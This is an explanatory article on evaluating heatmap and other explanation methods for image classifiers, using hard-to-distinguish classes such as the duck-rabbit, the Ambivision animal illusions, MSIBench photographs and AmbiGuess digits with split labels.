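# Testing explanation methods on image classes that are hard to tell apart

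## Explaining a choice between two similar image classes

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "duck", "rabbit" or "fire engine". Most classifiers today are neural networks. Their behaviour comes from millions of numbers that training adjusts, not from rules that a programmer wrote, so reading the code doesn't show why a picture got its label. Explanation methods try to supply the reason. Most often they produce a heatmap, also called a saliency map or attribution map, which scores each pixel or region of the picture by its importance to the classifier's output. Software usually displays the heatmap as a coloured overlay.

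It is hard to check whether a heatmap shows the real reason for a model's choice. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications that introduce or use measures of explanation quality, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. The field has not agreed on a standard measure. One response is to build test datasets whose classes share most of their visible features, so that only a small, known part of each image can justify the choice between them.

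### From pixels to probabilities

The classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. Researchers developed many of these methods for convolutional networks. In such a network, the early layers slide small filters over the grid and record where each filter's pattern occurs, such as an edge or a patch of colour. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones, so their filters respond to larger patterns such as eyes or wheels. The record for one filter is a feature map, a coarse grid that shows where the pattern occurs and how strongly.

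The last layer turns all this into one number per class, the logit, which is the raw score before any conversion to probabilities. A formula called softmax then does the conversion. If $y_c$ is the logit of class $c$, its probability is

$$p_c = \frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_k e^{y_k}}$$

where the sum runs over all classes. Raising every logit by the same amount changes no probability. And the ratio of two classes' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, however large the logits themselves are.

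### What the methods compute

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) start from the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. For each map, they compute the gradient of the chosen class's logit (how fast the logit would rise if the map's values rose a little) and average it into a single weight. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps with negative values set to zero, so it keeps only evidence in favour of the class. The heatmap is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the networks they describe.

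Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compare the picture with a reference image, often an all-black one, that stands for the absence of content. Their method, integrated gradients, fades the reference into the picture in small steps and accumulates the gradient at each pixel along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

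Here $x$ is the picture, $x'$ is the reference image and $F$ is the output being explained. The pixel scores add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, so the heatmap divides the entire change in the output among the pixels. The method uses gradients along a path from $x'$ to $x$ because the output levels off once the network is confident. A small change to any pixel then hardly affects the output, so the gradient at $x$ can be near zero even for pixels that matter a great deal.

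*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, a method that needs no access to the network's internals. LIME divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, greys out random selections of patches, and records the classifier's output for each altered copy. It then fits a simple linear model that predicts the output from the patches still present, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The patches' coefficients are the explanation, and LIME computes them separately for each class. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of patches can express the reason.

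Prototype methods change the classifier. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a network that stores ten prototypes per class, each the network's internal coding of a small patch from a training image. For a new picture, the network finds the patch that best matches each prototype and computes its logits as weighted sums of the similarity scores. The scores are therefore part of the classification, unlike a heatmap computed afterwards. One photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 for similarity to a clay-coloured sparrow's head and 1.447 for similarity to a Brewer's sparrow's head. A viewer still has to guess in what respect the two patches are alike.

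*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduces TCAV, a method that uses concepts a person can name, such as "striped", instead of pixels. To test this concept, a user collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by the values they produce at an inner layer of the network. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents stripes. TCAV then computes the share of zebra pictures for which a small step in that direction would raise the zebra logit. The result describes the whole class, not a single picture, and someone has to think of the concept first.

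### "Why duck?" and "why duck and not rabbit?"

An old drawing can look like either a duck or a rabbit. A hypothetical classifier uses three regions of it: the eye, the body, and the long shapes that are the rabbit's ears or the duck's bill ("ear" for short). Each region simply adds something to each logit.

| Region | Adds to "duck" logit | Adds to "rabbit" logit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
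| Eye | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Body | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Ear | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 8 | 7.5 | 0.5 |

Heatmaps for "duck" and "rabbit" would look almost the same, with the eye ranked first, the body second and the ear last. But the eye and the body contribute equally to both classes. Only the ear separates them, contributing 0.5 more to the score for duck, so between these two classes the model gives duck a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$, about 62%.

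The two heatmaps are pointwise explanations, which answer "why class A?" without comparing A with any other class. The last column of the table is a contrastive explanation, which answers "why class A and not class B?" The terms come from *Rethinking Saliency Maps* by Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), who count Grad-CAM and integrated gradients as pointwise and complain that existing quality measures mostly neglect the contrastive question. The pointwise maps in the example are correct, since the eye does add 4 to the duck logit, but they are no use to someone who wants to know why the answer wasn't "rabbit". According to several studies cited by Wang and Wang (2022) in *Why Not Other Classes?*, people who ask for a reason usually want a contrastive explanation.

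Wang and Wang also argue that pointwise maps are too easy to manipulate. If the body added 8 to both logits instead of 3, the logits would become 13 and 12.5. The difference would still be 0.5 and the model would still give duck 62%, but the body would now score higher than the eye on both heatmaps. The difference column would not change.

The same thing happens with photographs. Wang and Wang show a picture of a black-footed albatross to which a network gave a probability of 0.221 for albatross and 0.731 for northern fulmar, another seabird. Grad-CAM highlighted the bird for both classes. Wang and Wang also kept the negative values in the albatross map, which mark pixels that count against that class, and blurred those pixels. The albatross probability should have risen, but it fell to 0.013. When they repeated the test with a contrastive version of the map, which subtracts the scores of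 the rival classes, the probability rose to 0.835.

In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) reran the original experiments with their own code and got similar numbers, though their heatmaps did not look like the originals. On bird photographs, the ordinary maps for the two most probable classes differed mainly in intensity, while the contrastive maps were almost complementary. This complementary pattern is mathematically expected when two classes dominate, because whatever favours one counts against the other.

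Whether a heatmap is pointwise or contrastive depends partly on which output the user chooses to explain. If the user applies integrated gradients to the duck logit, the eye gets the highest score. For the duck probability in a two-class model, starting from a reference image where both logits are zero, the eye and body score zero as long as they contribute equally to both logits along the whole path. The ear then gets credit for the entire rise in probability from 0.50 to 0.62. In a model with a thousand classes, the eye would score again because it helps separate ducks from fire engines. According to Wang and Wang, researchers and popular software packages routinely mix up the two outputs.

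### Ambiguous images and confusable classes

The drawing and the seabird photograph are hard for different reasons. The drawing is an ambiguous image, meaning that more than one label is defensible. Newen, Hinkamp and colleagues (2025) use it in *Do you see what I see?* to argue that heatmaps for the two readings could be identical. Albatrosses and fulmars are confusable classes, which share most of their visible features even though each photograph has one correct label. The network in Wang and Wang's example mislabeled the seabird photograph.

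This matters for scoring. For the drawing, 62% duck may be a perfectly good answer, and no label can be used to determine which region the prediction should have depended on. Images from confusable classes have a correct label, so testers can check the prediction against it. If the designers also control what separates the classes, testers can check the explanation against that difference.

### Why easy classes make a weak test

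Suppose the classes were "duck" and "fire engine". Almost any feature of the duck distinguishes it from a fire engine, so a heatmap that highlights the duck will look right even if the network actually relied on the pond.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that a heatmap's appearance can be misleading. They ran an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without using a classifier, and its output closely resembled some methods' heatmaps. They also replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. Grad-CAM's heatmaps changed, as they should, but those of Guided Backpropagation, another gradient method, stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomized. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible, but the plus and minus signs of the scores no longer matched the original. Passing this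 test shows only that a heatmap depends on the network in some way.

Classes that are easily confused are a harder test for explanation methods because an outline of the animal is then a wrong explanation. The outline covers the eye and the body, which both classes have, and doesn't single out the ear, which distinguishes them.

An edge filter used in this way is a baseline, a simple alternative that an explanation method must beat. Measures of explanation quality should also be tested with a simple baseline. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) made a dummy heatmap with the value 0.5 at every pixel except for a single 0 and a single 1. On 1,000 photographs, the dummy heatmap had scores comparable to those of real methods on two published measures.

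Papers use "baseline" both for a competing method and for the reference image that integrated gradients takes as input. The formula multiplies each score by the pixel's difference from the reference, so every black pixel scores zero when the reference is black. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a killer whale whose black parts come out as unimportant. Alternatives include a blurred copy of the picture, random noise, and an average over many references, but each has its own bias. A blurred reference, for instance, favours fine detail because smooth areas hardly differ from their blurred versions.

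### Photographs come without an answer key

Judging whether an explanation is correct requires a ground truth, a known correct answer. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two kinds of ground truth, the features that determine the label in the data and the features that influence the model's output. A faithful explanation accurately reflects what the model used, so it has to match the second kind.

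An explanation can be correct without looking plausible to a user. Domeniconi and colleagues imagine a set of X-rays in which every picture with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. The network will learn the cross, so a heatmap that highlights it will be correct but look like nonsense to a user. With an ordinary photograph, nobody knows in advance whether there is a similar cue. As Dembinsky and colleagues point out, a person who sees an odd heatmap can't tell whether the model or the explanation is at fault.

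A network may use the leaf under a butterfly as well as the butterfly, so a box drawn around the butterfly may not contain everything the network used. Another approach is to cut pieces out of the photograph and measure how the output changes, but Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the output may fall only because the network wasn't trained on pictures with holes in them. They found no empirical test that could separate the effects of damaging the picture from those of a faulty model or a faulty explanation method, so they turned to mathematical axioms instead.

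Dataset designers have three substitutes for the missing ground truth: features they plant in the data, changes they measure in the model's output, and the performance of people who use the explanations. An experiment by Kim and colleagues uses all three. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each one, such as the word "cab". In one version of the dataset the caption always matched the class; in others, random words replaced some or all of the correct captions. They trained a network on each of four versions and tested it on photographs without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network had relied on the picture. They then showed heatmaps from two of the networks to 50 people and asked how important the picture and the caption had been. People correctly judged which was more important only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were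 very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

The experiment also shows that a model may rely more on other features than on the planted one. Even when the captions were always correct, the network relied more on the picture to recognise cabs, so a designer who assumed that the caption was the right answer would have marked accurate heatmaps as wrong. Designers can avoid this problem by making the planted feature the only way to predict the label. Domeniconi and colleagues placed six kinds of geometric shape on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books and drew the backgrounds for every class from the same pool. Their networks reached about 99% accuracy on new backgrounds, so they almost certainly used the shapes. It is still unclear which part of a shape they used, since one corner may be enough to tell a triangle from a circle.

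Measuring changes in the output tests an explanation more directly against the model. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the importance of a part $S$ as $f(x) - f(x \setminus S)$, the output for the whole picture minus the output without that part, and they use artificial data so that they can remove a part without leaving a hole. The experimenter still has to choose which output to use as $f$. Removing the eye from the duck-rabbit lowers the duck logit by 4 but leaves the 62% probability unchanged. Removing the ear lowers the duck logit by only 1 but leaves the model at 50–50. The pointwise heatmap will therefore pass a test that measures the logit, and the contrastive heatmap will pass one that measures the probability between the two classes.

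Dembinsky and colleagues consider studies with people the best way to find out whether explanations help anyone, but they separate these studies from tests of faithfulness, because people may find a false explanation convincing or be unable to understand a faithful one. The 52% in the caption experiment could therefore mean that the heatmaps were wrong, or that they were right and people misread them.

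## Ambivision, a dataset of optical illusions that merge two animals

Ambivision is a set of just over 200 computer-generated pictures that each merge two animals, one inside the body of the other. Newen and colleagues at TU Dortmund University introduced it in May 2025 to show the limitations of heatmaps and related explanation methods. The pictures are ambiguous, so if a horse has a penguin inside it, "horse" and "penguin" are both correct answers for a classifier.

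### The argument from the duck-rabbit

Newen and colleagues start from the duck-rabbit drawing, which viewers see as a duck if they take the animal to be looking one way and as a rabbit if they take it to be looking the other way. A heatmap can only show how much each place in the picture mattered. If both readings depend on the same places, the heatmaps for "duck" and "rabbit" could be identical, and comparing them would not explain why the model picked one animal. Newen and colleagues conclude that explanations should name concepts, such as the direction of the animal's gaze, instead of marking pixels.

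A contrastive heatmap would single out the ear region, where the two logits differ, but this would solve only part of the problem. Grad-CAM adds up the weighted feature maps of all the filters, so its heatmap shows where filters responded but not which ones. Suppose a network has one filter for bills and another for long ears, and both produce the same pattern $M$ over the ear region of the drawing. The bill filter has weight 1 for "duck", the ear filter has weight 0.5 for "rabbit", and all other weights are zero. The duck map is then $M$ and the rabbit map is $0.5M$. The software usually rescales each map to its own maximum before adding colour, which makes the two look the same. Subtracting the unscaled rabbit map from the unscaled duck map leaves $0.5M$, which points to the ear region but doesn't show that the network took it for a bill.

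The argument is most convincing here, because the reason for the network's choice is what it detected at a location, and a map of locations can't show that. Newen and colleagues make the same criticism of prototypes and of concepts that software finds by itself, because both consist of pieces cut out of pictures. They are more cautious about gaze, which they call one way, but not the only way, to tell the duck from the rabbit.

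### Thirty thousand prompts for 200 pictures

Newen and colleagues made the pictures with two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They needed about 150 prompts for each usable picture, or roughly 30,000 in total. Only 41 of the pictures are in colour, because convincing colour illusions were harder to produce.

The typed prompts could be short. *Uncertainty Quantification for Interpretable and Reliable Machine Learning* (Newen, 2025), a doctoral dissertation that includes a lightly revised version of the paper as a chapter, gives the example of a request for a black-and-white fusion of a tiger and a falcon. ChatGPT expanded this into a longer description of a picture with the tiger's stripes and the falcon's beak that would look like a crouching tiger from one angle and a swooping falcon from another.

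Newen and colleagues drew on Gestalt theory, a set of psychological rules about how people group what they see, to write the prompts. According to the rule of proximity, people tend to see things that are close together as belonging together, so parts of two animals can pass for one body. They also varied the art style and asked for animals that were moving, sitting, flying or eating. Owls kept facing the viewer, and if every owl in the set did so, a classifier could learn that a forward-facing animal is an owl. Asking for a flying owl gave more varied pictures.

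The main set contains only pictures whose two animals differ in the combination of eye position and gaze direction. In one picture, for example, the lion and the eagle look the same way, but their right eyes are in different places. Pictures that broke the rule went into a separate folder. Some of these contain more than two animals, and in at least one the two animals have the same eye position and gaze direction.

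This selection rule weakens the link between the dataset and the argument behind it. The duck and the rabbit share a single eye, but the lion's and the eagle's eyes are in different positions. A heatmap can show position, so a method could mark one eye for "lion" and the other for "eagle". The argument applies in full only to pictures where both animals use the same eye and differ in gaze alone, and Newen and colleagues don't report how many of those there are.

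### Eye, gaze and four versions of the data

Every picture comes with the names of both animals and a box around each. Two further labels describe where each animal is looking. The eye position $e = (e_x, e_y)$ is a point in the picture, and the annotators used the right eye if both were visible. The head direction $d = (d_x, d_y)$ is a vector of length 1. From these, Newen and colleagues define the gaze as

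$$g = e + \alpha d$$

where $\alpha$ sets the length of an arrow that starts at the eye. They chose $\alpha$ according to the image size so that the arrow would be easy to see. With an eye at (100, 80), a direction of (0.6, 0.8) and $\alpha = 50$, for example, the arrow ends at (130, 120). An animal that looks straight ahead is an exception, with $d = (0, 0)$. Its arrow has no length, so for this animal the formula gives only the position of the eye.

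"Gaze" here always means the gaze of the animal in the picture. Much of the earlier work on gaze and image classification instead recorded where human viewers looked, which is another way to find out which pixels matter to people.

The dataset comes in four versions. The first has the plain pictures, with the labels in a separate list. The second has arrows drawn into the pictures to show the gaze, the third has a circle marking the eye, and the fourth has marks at random places as a control. In all four, both animal names count as equally correct, whereas some other datasets record how people's labels split between the classes.

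### What the explanation methods marked

Newen and colleagues applied two heatmap methods, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, to their pictures. On a picture that combines a rabbit and a bear, the integrated-gradients maps for the two classes were very similar. The map for "bear" clearly marked the rabbit's head, and both maps marked parts of the bear's face. They report that the Grad-CAM maps poorly separated the areas where two animals intermingle.

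Newen and colleagues also tried PIP-Net, a network that, much like ProtoPNet, classifies a picture by comparing patches of it with stored prototypes. For the eagle class, it marked cheetah fur as well as eagle feathers, and one of its prototypes included a tiger's eyes. They had deliberately made the feathers resemble the fur, but they argue that a person would still draw a mental boundary between the two animals.

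The last method, ACE, looks for concepts without human help. It cuts pictures into segments, groups similar ones, and treats each group as a candidate concept. In one of three examples for the bird class, ACE found nothing useful. In another, it picked out the dots on a bird's wings, which many birds don't have. In the third, it marked something that might be wings, along with a meaningless patch at the bottom of the picture. It found neither eyes nor gaze direction. Newen and colleagues attribute this to the use of segments, since software can't cut a direction out of a picture.

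All of this evidence consists of examples. Newen and colleagues didn't measure how similar the maps for two animals were across the dataset, so a reader can't tell whether the rabbit-bear picture is typical or one of the worst cases. They also didn't compare the methods with a simple baseline such as an edge filter.

Some of the examples could also arise without any fault in the explanation method. Integrated gradients gives negative scores to pixels that lower the output. If the software displays only the size of the scores, the rabbit's head will be highlighted on the "bear" map even when it counts against "bear". If a PIP-Net prototype responds to both cheetah fur and eagle feathers, the most likely reason is that the network can't tell them apart. That would be a fault in the classifier, and the explanation would have shown it correctly.

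### Training classifiers with arrows and circles

The paper's main experiment tests classifiers, not explanations. Newen and colleagues took five networks already trained to classify ordinary photographs, three from the ResNet family and two from VGG. They trained these networks further on Ambivision, using three learning rates (the size of each training adjustment) and up to 1,000 passes through the data. They repeated this for plain pictures, pictures with arrows, pictures with marked eyes and pictures with random marks. An answer counted as correct if it named either animal, and they report the same results when only one animal counted.

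Arrows and eye marks both raised accuracy by more than 20% compared with plain pictures and with random marks. Newen and colleagues don't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative gain. The task remained hard even with the marks, as the accuracy axes of their plots are labelled only up to 60%. The eye marks worked best, and a mark close to the eye was enough.

Accuracy did not detectably improve, however, when the networks received the gaze as numerical coordinates. Newen and colleagues added these coordinates just before the final softmax step and passed the combined data through a small additional network.

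It matters a great deal whether the test pictures had marks on them. The paper and the dissertation both describe arrows in the training set, but neither specifies whether the test pictures had them too. If they did, the networks got a hint at test time from someone who already knew where the animals were. If they didn't, the networks learned something from the marks that carried over to plain pictures, which would be a more interesting finding. The published examples don't settle the question. A LIME explanation of a picture with a badger and a pigeon highlighted the arrow, so that picture must have had one, but the picture could have come from the training set.

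The dataset's small size is another reason for caution. If Newen and colleagues held out a fifth of the pictures for testing, they had about 40, and a gain of 20 points would mean eight more correct answers. With 40 pictures, the 95% margin of error for an accuracy of 40% is about plus or minus 15 points. The gain appeared in all five networks, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the runs aren't independent checks if they all used the same test pictures.

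### Gaze, or just a pointer to the head?

The experiment's result has a simpler explanation than gaze. An animal's eye is on its head, which is often the easiest part to recognise. In a confusing picture, a mark near the eye helps the network locate the head, and so do the arrows, because they start at the eye.

Two of the results fit this explanation well. A circle around the eye contains no information about direction, yet the circles worked better than the arrows. The coordinates didn't help when given as numbers, perhaps because the network received them only at the final step. By then it has already processed the picture, so it can't use the eye's position to examine that area more closely. The designers had also varied the gaze within every class to prevent anyone from guessing the animal from the arrow alone, so the coordinates give little information about the class unless the network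 combines them with the picture.

The random marks don't rule this explanation out. They show that a mark has to be in a useful place, but not whether an arrow's direction also matters. Testing that would require arrows that start at the eye and point in random directions. If these worked as well as the true arrows, gaze would have contributed nothing.

The experiment also doesn't show how a classifier decides when there are no marks. A network that does better with a circle around the eye may not have used the eye before, which could be why the circle helped. Newen and colleagues also present cases where the heatmaps looked better after training with arrows. On a picture of a fox and a bear, for example, the Grad-CAM map for each animal covered less of the other. But the two sets of maps come from different networks, so the classifier may have improved while Grad-CAM was accurate both times.

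An experimenter could test whether an unmarked classifier uses gaze by redrawing an eye so that the animal looks the other way, leaving the rest of the picture unchanged, and measuring the change in the logits. TCAV could also test whether gaze direction affects the score for a class, because Ambivision's labels make it easy to collect the examples it needs of animals looking left and right. Newen and colleagues tried only ACE, which has to discover its concepts by itself.

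### When identical heatmaps are correct

Newen and colleagues treat two similar heatmaps as a failure of the method, but the method may be working correctly. A patch of fur that raises both the bear logit and the fox logit belongs on both pointwise maps, just as the duck-rabbit's eye belongs to both animals. Similar maps could therefore come from a faulty method or from a classifier that uses the same pixels for both animals. To find out which, Newen and colleagues would have to change those pixels and measure the effect on each logit, which they didn't do.

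They also left out contrastive heatmaps, although Wang and Wang had published theirs three years earlier. These might separate the animals in many of the pictures, and a tester could use the labels to score the result, for instance by calculating how much of the evidence for "lion over eagle" falls inside the lion's box and outside the eagle's.

Even for the duck-rabbit, the two readings may depend on somewhat different parts of the drawing. Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, studied multimodal language models, which can answer questions about pictures. They moved a red circle across the drawing and recorded how the scores for "rabbit" and "duck" changed at each position. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the score shifted towards the rabbit when the circle was near the rabbit's mouth and towards the duck when it was near the duck's beak. The pattern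 resembled earlier measurements of where people look when they see each animal.

This experiment produces a kind of contrastive heatmap that differs between the two animals, which counts against the idea that no map of places could tell them apart. But the map has the same weakness as the arrows in Ambivision. Adding a circle changes what the model attends to, so the map shows which places can sway the answer, not which places produced the answer on the clean drawing.

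Without a circle, the models preferred the duck, but rotating the drawing slightly or adding the hint that the answer starts with "r" was enough to make the rabbit more likely. The hint had almost no effect on a picture that showed only a duck, which suggests that words can change which of two readings the models prefer, but only if the picture supports both.

The hint left every pixel unchanged, so the choice can depend on something outside the picture. Agate (2026), in *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, looked for where this choice happens inside a related model, LLaVA-1.6-7B, which has a vision part that encodes the picture and a language part that writes the answer. Agate used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal values into many separate features, and picked 15 features for each reading of an illusion. In 50 of 69 ambiguous pictures, the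 features for both readings were active together in the vision part. These included all 12 duck-rabbit pictures, even though the model nearly always described them as ducks.

The figure of 50 is weaker evidence than it seems, because Agate counted a group of features as active if it exceeded its median level on pictures that clearly showed the other reading. By that standard, about half of the plain duck pictures would count as having active rabbit features. If the 69 illusions behaved like plain pictures, we would expect about 35 of them to pass. The duck-rabbit's 12 out of 12 is much stronger evidence, since the probability of 12 passes by chance, at 50% each, is about 1 in 4,000.

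Agate then strengthened the rabbit features artificially, and a third of the captions changed to "rabbit". The same procedure failed on drawings that show either a young or an old woman, where the model still described a woman without giving her age at every strength Agate tried. Agate concludes that the language part of the model determines the reading. If this is right, a heatmap of the vision part could be nearly the same for both animals and still be accurate, because the reading is not yet determined at that stage. The finding doesn't carry over directly to the classifiers that Newen and colleagues used, which have no language part, but it does suggest that nearly identical maps can be faithful in a real network.

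### Explanations that people can use

Newen and colleagues could reply that all this misses their point. They want explanations to help people understand a model, and a perfectly faithful heatmap may not do that. RC Trust (2026), the research centre where Newen did her doctorate, likewise says that when two classes share their features, highlighted pixels don't help people understand why a model chose one reading, and that the dataset lets researchers test whether explanations are meaningful to humans.

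This is a good reply, and the objection about faithfulness doesn't refute it. As the filter example shows, someone who knows that the ear region determined the classification still doesn't know whether the network detected a bill there. But the claim is now about people, so it needs evidence from people. Newen and colleagues didn't ask anyone to use the heatmaps or to compare them with an explanation in terms of gaze. Experiments of this kind exist for other datasets, including the abstract animals of Two4Two.

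Another study in the dissertation shows why such tests are worth doing. Newen showed people a different explanation method, a map of where a classifier is uncertain, and found that its shaded background only confused them, although the shading was informative. An explanation based on gaze might have similar problems, since "the animal looks left" doesn't help much if the viewer can't tell which animal it refers to.

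This project has since added little to the debate. In January 2026 the public record of the paper by Newen and colleagues still listed only the first version, from May 2025, and the dissertation chapter reports the same experiments. The studies by Takatsuki and colleagues and by Agate use other pictures. Agate took most of them from AmbiBench, a similarly named but separate collection of 2,238 ambiguous images.

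### How multimodal models answer questions about illusions

Most recent work on illusions tests whether a model gives the right answer and does not examine explanation methods. *Illusory VQA* (Rostamkhani, Ansari and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. Its IllusionAnimals set has 1,100 test pictures. Most are scenes whose light and dark areas form the shape of an animal, such as a cat or an elephant, and some contain no hidden animal, as a check. Models that could name the animals in ordinary pictures did much worse on the hidden ones.

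Blurring the pictures helped the models a great deal, presumably because it removes the details of the scene and keeps the large shape. With the blur, the model BLIP-2 did better than the human participants, though there were only three of them. The fine details were therefore part of what kept the models from recognising the animals.

By 2026, researchers were asking what models do when a picture supports two answers. Takatsuki and colleagues asked models to list every animal in the picture. For illusions that turn from one animal into another when rotated, the models gave only about 10% of the probability to answers naming more than one animal, even at the angle where the two readings were evenly matched. They gave such answers at least 98% when a duck and a rabbit stood side by side. The models also counted one object in the illusions and two in the side-by-side pictures. So they could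 list two animals, but they treated the illusion as one object with one name, as people usually do.

*Beyond What Meets the Eye* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses photographs of real scenes that look like something they are not. In one, a mug full of milk seems to be upside down because the surface of the milk looks like the bottom of the mug. A model that misreads the scene may plan to turn the mug over before putting in a straw. The test set, MSIBench, has 904 such photographs. Yang and colleagues removed pictures with more than one valid interpretation, so each question has a correct answer, unlike the question of which animal is in an Ambivision picture.

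They tested 27 model configurations with true-or-false questions, open questions and short planning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the best-known models.

| Model | True or false | Open questions | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7 | 85.5 | 63.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.3 | 69.6 | 39.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3 | 50.5 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning effort | 56.4 | 55.8 | 57.0 |

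The models' scores differ widely. More reasoning raised GPT-5.5's scores but slightly lowered those of Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.5 Flash's lead warrants some caution, because another Gemini model drafted the questions and graded the open answers and the plans. The grading can't be the whole reason for the lead, since Gemini 3.5 Flash also came first on the true-or-false questions, which need no judge.

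None of these scores measures whether a heatmap is right. Yang and colleagues collected many of their photographs from sites such as Reddit, so a model might identify the mug from a discussion in its training data or from how the light falls on the milk. The score would be the same either way, but an explanation method that highlighted the milk would be correct only in the second case.

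## Images whose correct label is split between two classes

A split label gives each class a share of the correct answer, such as 50% "1" and 50% "4" for a handwritten digit midway between the two. It can show whether a classifier was as unsure as it should have been, which Ambivision can't do because it counts either animal as correct. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) introduced AmbiGuess, a program that generates ambiguous images and gives each one a split label.

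Weiss and colleagues built it to test supervisors, which are programs that monitor a classifier and raise an alarm when its answer is likely to be wrong. Existing test sets contain too few ambiguous images for this. From the 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they looked through the 300 on which a classifier was least certain and picked out only 18 as possibly ambiguous.

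### One bit of uncertainty

Entropy measures the uncertainty of a label or a prediction in bits. If $p_c$ is the share of class $c$, then

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

A digit labelled half 1 and half 4 has a label entropy of one bit, the same as a coin toss, while a clear 4 has an entropy of zero. If a classifier gives each digit a 50% probability of being a 1 and a 50% probability of being a 4, its prediction is right for the first digit but wrong for the clear 4. No classifier could do better on the first digit from the picture alone, and the same is true of images in the zone where Two4Two's two classes of abstract animal overlap.

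The outputs match, but their explanations should differ. The first digit's uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from the data, and more training can't remove it. The uncertainty about the clear 4 comes from the classifier and is usually epistemic, meaning that the classifier hasn't learned enough, perhaps because the training set has few 4s written that way. An explanation of the first prediction should point to whatever makes the image fit both digits, and an explanation of the second should point to whatever the classifier failed to learn.

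### How AmbiGuess makes an in-between image

AmbiGuess uses autoencoders, which are networks made of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses an image into a few numbers, in this case two, and the decoder rebuilds the image from them. The two numbers are the image's coordinates on a plane. The decoder can also generate a new image from a point that matches no existing image, so a point between the 1s and the 4s may produce a blend of a 1 and a 4.

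An autoencoder trained on all ten digits can place other digits between two classes. In an example from Weiss and colleagues, the path from the 0s to the 7s passes through the 4s. They therefore trained separate autoencoders for each pair of classes, 20 per pair, or 900 for ten classes.

They also had to keep the two classes apart on the plane. Another network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish encoded images from points drawn at random from two target clouds, one for each class. Training the encoder to make the discriminator fail pushes the encoded images into the clouds. If the clouds are centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0) with a standard deviation of 1, few training images end up near (0, 0), where the decoder produces its most ambiguous images.

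The discriminator also supplies the split label. Its output $D(z, c)$ serves as an estimate of how well the point $z$ fits class $c$, and AmbiGuess rescales the two outputs so that they add up to 1:

$$q_1 = \frac{D(z,1)}{D(z,1)+D(z,4)}$$

With outputs of 0.3 for "1" and 0.2 for "4", for example, the label would be 60% "1" and 40% "4".

To choose points, the program lays a grid over the area between the clouds and labels the centre of each cell. It drops cells where one class clearly dominates. Among the rest, it favours cells where a small step changes the image a lot, because these give more varied images. It then picks a random point in a chosen cell, decodes it, labels it, and discards the image if the two classes' shares are too far apart.

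Weiss and colleagues generated 20,000 training images and 10,000 test images for MNIST, and the same numbers for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of ten kinds of clothing, shoes and bags. In the test sets, the two classes' shares of the label differ by at most 0.25, so the labels range from 50/50 to 62.5/37.5, and their entropy from 1 bit down to about 0.95. A tester can use these images to compare ambiguous digits with clear ones, but would need a new set with a looser limit to test whether an explanation responds to intermediate degrees of ambiguity.

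### Checking the split labels

The accuracy of the labels depends on the discriminator. Weiss and colleagues discarded any autoencoder whose discriminator correctly classified fewer than 90% of ordinary images. This is a sensible check, but it tests the discriminator on clear images. It doesn't show that 60/40 is the right label for a point between the two classes, where the discriminator had few training images.

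They also reviewed 300 random test images from each dataset by eye. They considered only a few of the digit images bad, meaning clearly unambiguous or not a digit at all. Good ones included an 8 blended with a 3, and a 0 with the top bar of a 7. In one bad image, most people would see a plain 0, but the discriminator gave "1" a high share because of a barely visible slanted line inside the 0. A blend of 1 and 4 was borderline. Someone who knows the intended pair can find both digits, but neither is clearly visible, and some people might not accept the image as a digit.

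The clothing images were less convincing. Weiss and colleagues found that realistic ambiguity is impossible between most of the classes, since no real item is halfway between a shoe and a bag. They lowered the standard and required only that an image would make a person hesitate. Most images were overlays of two items, and in some of them one item dominated. For example, most people would simply call one of the images an ankle boot. Weiss and colleagues published no counts for either dataset and recommend a proper experiment with people as future work.

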